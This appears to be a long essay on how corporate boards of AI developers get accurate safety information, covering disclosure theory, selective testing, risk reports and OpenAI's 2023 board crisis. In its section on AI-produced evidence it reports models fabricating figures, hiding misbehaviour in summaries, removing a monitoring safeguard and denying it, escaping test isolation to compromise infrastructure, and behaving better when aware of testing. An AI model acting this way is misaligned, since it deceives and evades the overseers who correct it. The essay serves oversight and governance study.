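If management lacks a result half the time, it withholds scores below 0.41. If it lacks one only a tenth of the time, it withholds scores below 0.24. It hides a score about equally often in both cases, a little over a fifth of the time, because in the second case it has a result more often, which offsets the lower threshold. But when management reports no score, it is much more likely to be hiding a bad one in the second case (68%) than in the first (29%).

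Outsiders faced this problem with OpenAI in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged not having publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. Until then, outsiders could not have drawn any conclusion from OpenAI's silence, because they did not know the episode had happened. The company promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

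Management can also hand over only part of the evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of an investment record with a private trial period whose length outsiders do not know. The manager can drop the bad early returns and present the rest as the whole record. A testing team does the same thing if it tries six ways of provoking a model and reports on only four.

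A report can also mislead by presenting accurate but old evidence without a date. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), the sender privately knows how old an accurate observation is. If certifying the date costs anything, full disclosure is impossible, and senders certify fresh observations and leave stale ones undated. A director who sees an undated test result should therefore suspect that it came from an earlier version of the AI model.

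People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. The senders held back unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of what was left out unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Directors seldom get that kind of feedback.

Directors can protect themselves by reducing their doubt about which results exist. They can ask for a dated list of every test the company planned, ran or abandoned, and look for entries with no result. Management can also confirm in writing that it has no other relevant results. Leaving out a relevant result would then require a false statement, and most people are much less willing to make one than to omit something.

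### Choosing what to test

A company can avoid holding bad evidence by not producing it. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) analyses senders who privately choose what to learn before deciding what to reveal. For example, a team that doesn't want to know whether a model can help with a certain kind of attack can postpone the test until after release and truthfully report that it has found no such ability.

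*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds that asking to see the test plan can backfire when evidence is expensive, because a visible plan lets the sender commit to gathering less evidence. A board that has seen a thin plan and said nothing can hardly object later to thin results. The paper's model assumes that nobody can hide or falsify evidence, and it leaves open whether visible plans do better where hiding is possible, as it certainly is in a company. A board should probably still ask for the plan, but it needs to approve what is in it.

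Honest teams can also select evidence without noticing. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team accepts every pass but reruns each failure once, in case the software was faulty, that chance rises to 36%. With up to four reruns, it rises to 67%. Each rerun may be reasonable on its own, since evaluation software often breaks.

Something similar happens if a developer runs the same tests on many versions of a model during training and keeps adjusting the training until the model passes most of them. The released version will then do well on those tests, whether or not it has become safer otherwise. Directors can ask how often the team checked passing results for faults, compared with failing ones, and whether it gave the final model any tests that had not been used during training.

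### Judges who want the release

Somebody has to decide whether a borderline score counts as a failure. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has the company's own experts draft each risk report, the periodic document that sets out the risks of its models and its reasons for continuing. The chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. After approving the report, they send it and their decisions to the board and the trust. The board and the trust must give explicit approval themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to dangers that other developers already create.

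The policy sets a stricter standard for outside reviewers. They should have reasons to be candid, no financial interest in Anthropic, and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Hardly anyone inside the company who writes or approves the report would qualify, since employees hold equity estimated at about $44 million each on average. Even an honest person who hopes for a good result tends to look for mistakes in a bad one, but to ask only whether a good one is good enough to use.

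The board is partly protected because it receives the internal criticism along with the report, and because at least 200 employees receive the unredacted version and could notice a gross distortion. A director might read the criticism first and then check whether the report changed in response. If the file contains no serious objection to the release of a powerful new model, the director should ask who had the chance to object. For much the same reason, Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for a separate team to give boards a more accurate picture of risk.

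### What a summary leaves out

Suppose engineers record that a model had 100 chances to sabotage a piece of work, all under one set of conditions, and took none of them. Their manager writes that the team observed no sabotage. An executive changes this to "the model does not sabotage its work", and the board paper lists the risk as low.

Each version is a fair summary of the one before it, but the last one leaves out the uncertainty. A model that sabotages 1% of its tasks has a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure. If staff gave that model 10,000 similar tasks a day, it would sabotage about 100 of them. The engineers could have explained this in a minute, but nobody on the board knew to ask.

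Published documents have the same weakness. One example is the system card, in which a developer describes a model and its test results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises Anthropic's card as thorough and honest about its limits, but concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. One reason it gives is that the card underestimates how often the model can tell it is being tested, and a model that can tell may behave better than it would in actual use.

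A percentage without the number of attempts, or a conclusion without an explanation of how it could be wrong, suggests that somebody has removed the uncertainty. A director can find out at what stage this happened by picking one sentence from a board paper and asking for every earlier version of it, back to the original test. Doing this once a quarter, without announcing the sentence in advance, takes the company little work.

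### A stricter board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) explains why supervising management harder can make these problems worse. Directors both advise and supervise the chief executive, and they need information from him to do either. A chief executive who shares what he knows gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to overrule him.

Adams and Ferreira's 2005 working paper turns this into a condition. Let V be the chief executive's uncertainty about the best project without the board's advice, and v the smaller uncertainty he has with it. Let b be how much he values staying in control, and I the board's independence, from 0 to 1. He shares his information only if

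V − v ≥ I × v × (b − v).

The left side is the benefit of better advice. On the right, I × v is the extra probability that an informed board will take the decision away from the chief executive, and b − v is what he loses if it does. With a bias of 0.1, V is 0.083 and v is 0.031, as in the release example. If b is 3, a value chosen only for illustration, he tells everything to a board whose independence is 0.57 or less and nothing to a more independent one.

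So in this model, as the board gets tougher, candour stops all at once rather than fading. *Biased Boards* applies the Crawford and Sobel approach to investment decisions and finds a similar break, with communication perfect up to a certain level of disagreement and worthless beyond it.

Adams and Ferreira also show that if the chief executive is very likely to be the only one with the facts, shareholders should always prefer a board he will talk to. That condition describes most AI developers quite well, so the result is a serious argument against filling their boards with aggressive outsiders. But the chief executive talks to a friendly board because he wants its advice. If no director knows anything about whether an AI model can escape from its test environment, V and v are nearly equal for that question, and he has little reason to consult even a friendly board. Adams and Ferreira's model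 also includes only shareholders' losses.

A company can try to separate the board's job of advising the chief executive from its job of overseeing him. Some European countries have a supervisory board apart from the management board, and Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee does part of the same work elsewhere. The chief executive can then take advice from one group without helping the other overrule him. In *Biased Boards*, information also flows better, other things being equal, when the board can commit in advance to how it will respond to each possible report. A safety framework with fixed responses to test results is a partial commitment of this kind.

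A chief executive's willingness to tell the board what he knows also depends on what he has at stake. In *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?* (Adams and Ferreira, 2009), owning shares and enjoying control have opposite effects on that willingness. Founders who run AI companies usually have a great deal of both, so the theory does not predict whether they will tell their boards more or less.

Directors who have recently blocked a proposal should compare the papers they received before and after they blocked it. If the later papers are shorter or offer fewer options, or if management now raises decisions only once they are urgent, that suggests management has started to tell the board less.

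### When AI systems produce the evidence

When AI models write most of a developer's code, they also write some of the code that tests them. Anthropic, short of time, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating that same model. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay, cites this from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, where the company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it.

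A developer in this position has to show both that the model is safe and that it did not interfere with the evidence. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 argues separately that the model was unable to undermine the assessment, partly on the grounds that it was not reliable enough on complex tasks. That may well have been true in February 2026, but the argument weakens as models become more capable, which is when a board would most want to rely on it.

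Models also do much of the judging. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* complains that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers had only days. Anthropic has checked for favouritism, the most obvious problem. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of its later card for Mythos Preview, the company asked models to rate transcripts, some of which it said Claude had written. An older, smaller model gave those transcripts noticeably higher scores, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of ten.

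That is reassuring about favouritism, but an impartial judge can still miss the same things as the model it is judging. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that evaluators from one family of models may agree because they share assumptions. Approval from three such evaluators is weaker evidence than approval from three independent ones, and a board paper that mentions only the agreement will not show the difference.

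AI models have already introduced false information into the reporting chain. Financial Express summarises six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, models in training put instructions into their own task summaries in order to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user. In another, a model could not find the figures it had been asked for, so it invented some and attributed them to the requested source.

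Two incidents from October involved the safeguards themselves. Business Today reports that one OpenAI model, reviewing messages under an instruction not to send any, found possible misbehaviour by an AI system but did not raise an alert, because that would have meant sending a message. Another removed a monitoring safeguard during a coding task and denied it when asked. OpenAI changed its review system to block such attempts and began looking for a wider tendency to avoid oversight. The first incident could happen without bad intentions, through following an instruction too literally, but the board would have been equally uninformed in both cases.

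A board also cannot assume that a model stays inside its test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that got around the controls isolating them from the internet during internal security evaluations in July. The models compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to the AI platform Hugging Face. Test results are weaker evidence when the tested model can reach the infrastructure that stores them.

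Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that once AI can automate research, developers hold analyses of AI threats to very high standards of evidence and examine carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

Directors can ask, without reading any code, which steps between the test and the board paper a person carried out, and which claims rest only on a model's account of its own work. They can also ask the company to plant a few known faults and see how many reach the final report. If the reporting system misses planted faults, a clean report from it is weak evidence that no other faults exist.

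### When reputation keeps reports honest

Executives have a good reply to much of this theory. They deal with the same directors for years, a reputation for straight talking is valuable, and everyone at a company with a public mission supposedly wants the same thing. Companies also volunteer bad news that the classic models would rule out. Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial number of negative surprises in managers' earnings forecasts.

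Wolitzky's lecture notes show that a shared purpose makes full honesty possible if both sides would choose the same action given the same facts. People can share a mission, however, and disagree about an action. A director and a chief executive may both want AI to benefit humanity and still disagree about a three-month delay, because the chief executive thinks it would let a less careful rival take the lead. Their aims differ on that decision, and the board most needs precise reports on decisions of this sort.

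A mild dislike of lying has only a limited effect on reports. In the release example, it helps steer the two sides towards the two-category report instead of a meaningless one, but it does not create a third category. Adams and Ferreira consider reputation in the reverse case, where directors shade their advice to influence the chief executive. They expect directors' wish to seem forthright to reduce this shading but not end it, because directors care more about being seen to serve shareholders.

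A board can learn more by asking two people separately. If it will respond to any disagreement between their reports with a decision both dislike, each does best to tell the truth as long as the other does. This could work with two product teams that both dread a delay. It works less well with a product team and a safety team, because the safety team may be happy with a delay and could get one by disagreeing.

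A board can judge managers by their record only if it eventually learns whether they were right. If an executive promises that a product will be ready in June, the board knows in June whether to believe the next promise. Rare disasters seldom provide such a test. Suppose management calls the risk of a disaster negligible when it is really 2% a year. There is a 67% chance that the disaster won't happen in the next twenty years, in which case the managers who were wrong will have an excellent record. Directors can test their managers' judgement earlier by asking them to write down, before each evaluation, what result they expect and what they would do about a worse one.

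## When directors stopped trusting the chief executive: OpenAI's board in 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The following Tuesday, it agreed to take him back. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sued the company, and most of the people involved in Altman's dismissal and return gave sworn evidence at the trial in April and May 2026. As a result, outsiders know more about this episode than about any other boardroom dispute at an AI developer.

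OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME points out. Three of the six directors were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the three outsiders used their majority to remove Altman as chief executive.

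### What the directors say they were not told

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the board learned about it on Twitter (Silicon UK, *OpenAI Board ‘Not Aware Of ChatGPT Launch’*). She told the court much the same, adding that she was used to the board not being informed (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). She also testified that she first heard of the launch because an employee asked another director whether the board knew (Slashdot, *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*). McCauley also testified that the board had no notice. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*,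 2026).

This is the best established of the complaints, because three directors agreed on it under oath. It may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and managers who expected a minor release may not have thought to tell the board.

The second complaint concerns the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned it. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch report, McCauley testified more generally about directors' worries that Altman was not disclosing potential conflicts of interest. Owning a fund on paper does not prove that the owner profits from it, but directors who do not know about the ownership cannot ask whether he does.

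By contrast, Altman and Brockman told the board that they both had a financial interest in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and did not vote on a proposed deal with it. Zilis still thought the deal came "out of left field" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), but she could weigh it knowing who stood to gain.

The complaint about safety is the most serious and the hardest to establish precisely. Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions", and that directors therefore could not tell how well those processes worked. The most specific sworn example comes from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. She testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip review by the deployment safety board, an internal committee that reviewed new models before release. Futurism's *Under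 Oath* reports that the statement was incorrect and that Murati answered no when a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman was telling the truth.

Altman made that statement to Murati, not the board, so it does not by itself show that he misled directors. It also does not show whether the model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo, went without a review. Sutskever, who included the episode in his evidence to the board, later said he did not know whether it had.

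Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and their paid expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released the model without review and told colleagues it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). If the facts are as he assumed, he is probably right, because the directors could not tell from a harmless release whether the committee had reviewed the next model.

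In October 2023 the directors also disagreed over Toner, who had published a paper that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her. According to the TechCrunch report, Altman misled another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. The directors could check this claim more easily than any of the others because they only had to ask McCauley.

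### Evidence from two executives, mostly from one

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition, which a LessWrong forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He got that majority when several directors left in quick succession. He then approached the independent directors, who asked him for screenshots.

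Sutskever sent D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it only to those three, as a disappearing message, because he feared a leak. He also sent a similar memo about Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. When a lawyer for OpenAI questioned Sutskever about the memo's claims, he repeatedly answered that Murati had told him and that he had not checked. The memo's account of why Altman left an earlier job had reached him from another executive through Murati. He did not speak to that executive, or to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion about the safety review was in question, or to Diane Yoon, who had attended some of the meetings described. The memo suggested that directors talk to two other employees, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever did not know whether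 anyone had.

The board had less independent evidence than it seemed to have. Two senior executives, Murati and Sutskever, had come forward, but on many points Sutskever was repeating what Murati had told him. He did know some things first-hand, such as that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever testified that he had fully believed Murati at the time but had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is, and he now called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

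The directors also had their own experience to draw on. According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), Toner told the court that the decision started with Sutskever's approach, but that the board acted on "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". Such a pattern can be a good reason to lose trust in someone, but it is much harder to explain to other people, and the board soon had to explain it to several hundred employees.

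### Why the board gave no warning

Toner said the board acted by surprise because Altman would otherwise "do everything in his power to undermine the board" before it could dismiss him. Sutskever similarly said that if Altman had heard about the discussions, he would have found a way to "make them disappear".

Checking the memo properly would have increased that risk. Suppose the directors had quietly interviewed six witnesses, and each had a 10% chance of telling Altman. The chance that he would have found out is

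1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%.

So the directors had some reason to hurry, but acting in secret meant they could not hear Altman's side, prepare Microsoft or find out how the staff would react. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". He thought the board had rushed because its members were inexperienced in board matters, and at the trial he described the dismissal as a "Hail Mary".

Toner was probably right that Altman could rally people against the board, since he and his supporters did so within days. Acting in secret only postponed this until after the vote, when the board had very little it could show anyone to support its decision.

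### Five days in November

The board announced the dismissal on Friday and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman, who had just lost his board seat, quit the company. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but nobody had told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, in advance. He learned of it when someone pulled him out of a meeting, according to Windows Central's *Satya Nadella believes Sam Altman was fired out of jealousy*. He asked the directors for their reasons and found the answer inadequate. People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft-OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown* reports that he called their handling of it "amateur city" in court.

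Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that it could be consistent with the mission. This was at least arguable for a nonprofit created to make AI safe, but alarming for employees to hear from a director. McCauley testified that she and others heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

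The directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and letting Anthropic take over the leadership. The talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled the other directors being "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner has publicly denied arranging the call and denied that the other directors supported a merger.

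Hundreds of employees signed an open letter calling for Altman and Brockman to return, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a summary of reporting by The Verge, says more than 750 signed and threatened to resign and join Microsoft. The threat was believable because Nadella had planned to hire Altman and other staff. Venture capitalists who had invested in OpenAI also pressed for Altman's return, and many employees owned shares that the crisis could have made worthless.

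Sutskever also signed the letter, and later said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. On November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, while Bret Taylor, a software executive, joined as chair and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the new board. In a message to staff, which OpenAI published, Altman said the company had not lost a single employee.

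### Where the witnesses agree and disagree

Both sides agree that trust had broken down. Altman said so on the witness stand, where he also spoke of "a big difference of opinion" with the board. The former directors and Sutskever say that he caused the breakdown by being dishonest, which Altman denies. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he testified, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and he said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

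These accounts overlap more than they seem to. A chief executive can badly misinform directors without meaning to deceive them, for instance because he is always in a hurry or tells each person what they would like to hear. Murati's complaint fits either explanation. She presented it mainly as a concern about management, "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", rather than about unsafe models. She also said that he was at times deceptive. Only Altman knows what he intended, but a board can find out whether it received correct information without knowing his intent.

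Murati's position is unclear. She supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. According to the Verge summary, she privately supported the dismissal while discussing Altman's return with him. She may have wanted the board to restrain him rather than dismiss him, or she may have changed her mind when the company looked likely to collapse.

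Toner and Taylor disagree about what the employees' letter proves. Taylor, who also testified in 2026, had responded in 2024 to Toner's podcast interview by pointing out that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Toner says they signed because they thought the only alternative was the end of the company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that this was why she signed. She feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The signatures are therefore rather weak evidence of whether employees trusted Altman, though they are good evidence of what employees feared.

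Nadella denies demanding that Altman return, and Wang reports that he describes his aim as stabilising OpenAI. McCauley, however, said he seemed interested in restoring the previous leadership. Nadella's plan to hire OpenAI's staff weakened the board whether or not he asked it for anything.

Nearly all of these witnesses have something at stake. Altman was defending his job and reputation, and Toner and McCauley were defending their decision. Murati now runs a rival company. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. Sutskever's evidence deserves some extra weight because he was criticising the person who runs a company in which he estimated his own stake at about $7 billion.

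### What the law firm found

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers, acting as a committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report.

WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him. According to the firm, worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe or secure did not cause the dismissal, and neither did the speed of its work, its finances, or what it had told investors and customers. The firm found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without telling the most important stakeholders.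 OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reports Taylor's statement that the firm thought the board had acted in good faith.

The finding about product safety does not contradict Toner, though people often cite it against her. She complained that the board could not rely on what it heard about safety processes. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive for that reason without believing that any particular product is dangerous. According to the summary, the old board's public statement also accurately described its decision and reasons. That statement accused Altman of a lack of candour, so WilmerHale confirmed that this was the board's real reason, but the summary does not establish whether the accusation was true.

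Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and GeekWire reports that Altman and Microsoft executives had exchanged messages about possible directors in the days after the dismissal. These facts are a reason to treat the review with some caution, but not to dismiss it. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence. But outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence while the full report is private.

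### What the jury decided

Musk's lawsuit claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit into a profit-making business, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted about $150 billion to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman and Brockman to be removed. The old board's knowledge came up mainly because it was relevant to Altman's honesty and to whether the nonprofit really controlled the business.

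On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*) or reach the separate question about Microsoft (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding on timing (Fortune, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*).

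The verdict has little to do with the board. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the deadlines for the three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. All of them fall before the launch of ChatGPT, so the jurors could decide the case without considering whether anyone misled the directors in late 2022 or 2023. Musk said he would appeal, but even if he wins, a new trial might not settle whether Altman deceived the board, because that was never one of the claims.

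### What would have reached the board sooner

The directors could have learned each of the disputed facts from someone other than Altman. For the launch of ChatGPT, an administrator could have sent them a monthly list of planned public releases. The list would have to include small releases, because a rule to report "major" launches might well have missed a research preview. An employee thought the board should know about the launch and raised it with a director, but a board cannot count on that happening in time.

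If OpenAI had required a signed yearly declaration of outside interests, Altman would have had to list the Startup Fund or knowingly omit it. Zilis's case shows the limits of declarations. She had twins with Musk in 2021 while serving on the board, but did not tell Altman and Brockman that he was the father until July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. Someone else should therefore check the declarations. This is easy for a fund that carries the company's name, because its legal documents identify the owner.

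On safety, the directors could have asked for the deployment safety board's own records of when each released model was reviewed, or who had waived the review and why. If the record for GPT-4 Turbo had cited legal advice, a director could have phoned Kwon to confirm it. The safety board's secretary could send such records directly to the directors, and an internal audit team could check a few each year.

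If the outside directors had met regularly without executives present, they would probably have discovered that the report about McCauley and Toner was false. Sutskever said he had not dealt with either woman often in 2023, and it is easier to set people against each other when they seldom talk.

Routine checks of this kind would also have made it easier for the board to investigate discreetly. Directors who regularly received the safety records for every model could have examined one model's records without alerting anyone to their suspicions by suddenly asking for them. They would also have had much less need to know whether Altman meant to deceive them, though the checks would not have shown this.

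After the review, OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors, adopted new governance guidelines and created more board committees. It added a board safety committee in May 2024. The conflict policy addresses the complaint about the Startup Fund. In announcing the changes after the review, OpenAI did not expressly promise to notify the board of new releases, although the guidelines may cover this.

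### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

The board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman from his job and his board seat, and WilmerHale agreed. But that right did not extend to the people who built the models, who could leave, or to the computing power, much of which came from Microsoft. Nadella testified that he had also made sure Microsoft had access to the intellectual property the partnership produced. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could probably have continued much of the same work, leaving the directors in control of a company with hardly anyone in it. Nadella made a similar point at the time when he told customers that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". In court he said he had meant to reassure customers that their products would keep working, according to The American Bazaar.

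Better evidence might have changed this balance somewhat. Murati and Nadella both asked the board for its reasons and came away unsatisfied. If the directors could have shown them a safety record that contradicted something Altman had told the board, some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter, and Nadella would have found it more awkward to offer Altman a job. The directors may have held back partly to protect Murati and Sutskever, whose names appeared throughout the evidence. A board that receives documents routinely can quote them without exposing whoever came forward.

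Evidence alone might not have been enough, because employees would still have held shares and Microsoft would still have planned to hire them. A board that may one day need to dismiss a founder also needs a successor who has agreed to stay. OpenAI had two interim chief executives in five days, and the first wanted Altman back. Directors should also know the senior researchers well enough to guess how they will react, and should have a written explanation ready to give staff and the largest partners within hours of the announcement.

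The board could also have stopped short of dismissal, for example by putting Altman on leave while an outside firm investigated. This would have given him time to organise, which Toner feared. But he organised anyway, and employees would have had a reason to wait for the investigation's result before deciding whether to leave.

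## Deciding what must reach the board, when, and whether it may say no

Directors have to decide in advance what management must report to them, or they may learn about a launch from social media. A reporting rule should cover what a report contains, how often reports are due, which events cannot wait for the next report, and who writes them. It should also specify what directors may do after reading a report, which companies often leave vague.

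Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday. If management only has to tell the board, the release goes ahead whatever the directors think. If management has to consult the board, it must listen to objections but can go ahead anyway. If it needs the board's approval, it can't release the model until the directors agree. If the board instead has the power to halt a release, the model comes out unless the directors act. Both approval and the power to halt let the board say no, but when directors are silent because they are busy or badly informed, a release that needs approval is blocked, while one they could only halt goes ahead.

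Requiring frequent reports can make teams rush the tests behind them. Anthropic's first safety policy called for evaluations every three months. According to Anthropic (2026), the company finished one round three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months so that its teams would not rush. That was reasonable, since a hurried test can miss what a model can do. But an AI company's work can change a lot in six months, as the rapid growth of agent-led research at Anthropic during 2026 showed. A board could ask for a thorough report twice a year and a one-page monthly update listing new models, changes to safeguards and overdue tests.

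The people who tested a model know it best, but they usually work for managers who want to release it, so a board may prefer a draft from a separate risk team. The board then needs to be told if that team changes. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*. A director who relied on the team's work would have needed to find out which account was right.

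### Anthropic's risk reports, step by step

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 8, 2026, the staff who draft a risk report must describe how the company's models could cause a catastrophe, the test results, the protections in place and the danger that remains. They must also explain whether the benefits justify that danger and review what has changed since the last report, including any safety goals the company missed.

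Anthropic then asks the drafters' colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for approval. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two. Since the officer is a member of staff, the chief executive would presumably prevail.

The board and the trust receive the report only after that approval. Anthropic promises to send it promptly but sets no deadline. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the chief executive ratifies a proposal from his own staff, and the board and the trust monitor what he decided. Their monitoring can improve the next decision but does little for the current one, because a risk report mostly describes models that customers or staff are already using.

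The exception is a report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. Both the board and the trust must approve it. Suppose Anthropic finds that a model could help a small group make a dangerous pathogen, but argues that competitors' models already offer the same help, so withholding its own would protect nobody. The report must then compare the rivals' models and protections with Anthropic's, explain how much the comparison mattered, and describe the benefits of continuing. It must also say what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

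It makes sense to want a second opinion on this argument, because it could excuse almost any release as long as one competitor is equally careless. But a report that wrongly describes the danger as low needs no vote, and that is arguably the worse mistake, because nobody will be on guard. The exception also gives management a reason to understate its reliance on the comparison with competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe a similar problem with the earlier policy. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level of capability, because doing so would have triggered expensive protections or even a pause.

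To test whether a report needs their vote, directors can strike out every passage about rivals and check whether the conclusion still holds. If it doesn't, the report needs their approval, whatever management has called it.

The board has a firmer say over the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The board has used this power often, since Anthropic issued five versions between late February and early July 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its commitments. Directors should therefore check whether a proposed change affects what they will be told or asked. An earlier version of the policy had the board approve evaluations in advance, but Anthropic dropped this in October 2024 because its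 best tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. The company had also described the board as ultimately responsible for approving the deployment of new frontier models, but under the present procedure the directors ordinarily get notice instead.

### How a model can wait seven months

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date", which may be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this date in July 2026 so that staff would not have to add very recent changes to a long report at short notice.

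If Anthropic publishes a report on January 31, 2027, with a coverage date of January 1, the report can leave out a model released on January 2. The next report is due by July 31, so the public may have been using the model for 210 days before a full risk report covers it. If Anthropic publishes the next report after three months instead, the wait is 118 days. The board and the trust may see that report somewhat earlier than the public, but only after the chief executive has approved it.

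A model withdrawn soon after release could be left out of the reports entirely. The July report has to cover the models publicly available on its coverage date, so if Anthropic had withdrawn the January model in June, the report would not need to include it.

In the meantime, the company produces other documents, the most useful of which is the system card that comes out with each new model. The card does not have to include an assessment of the overall danger from everything the company is running or a justification for going ahead, which Williams and Freund think risk reports add. The risk report procedure also does not require anyone to show directors a system card before customers can read it.

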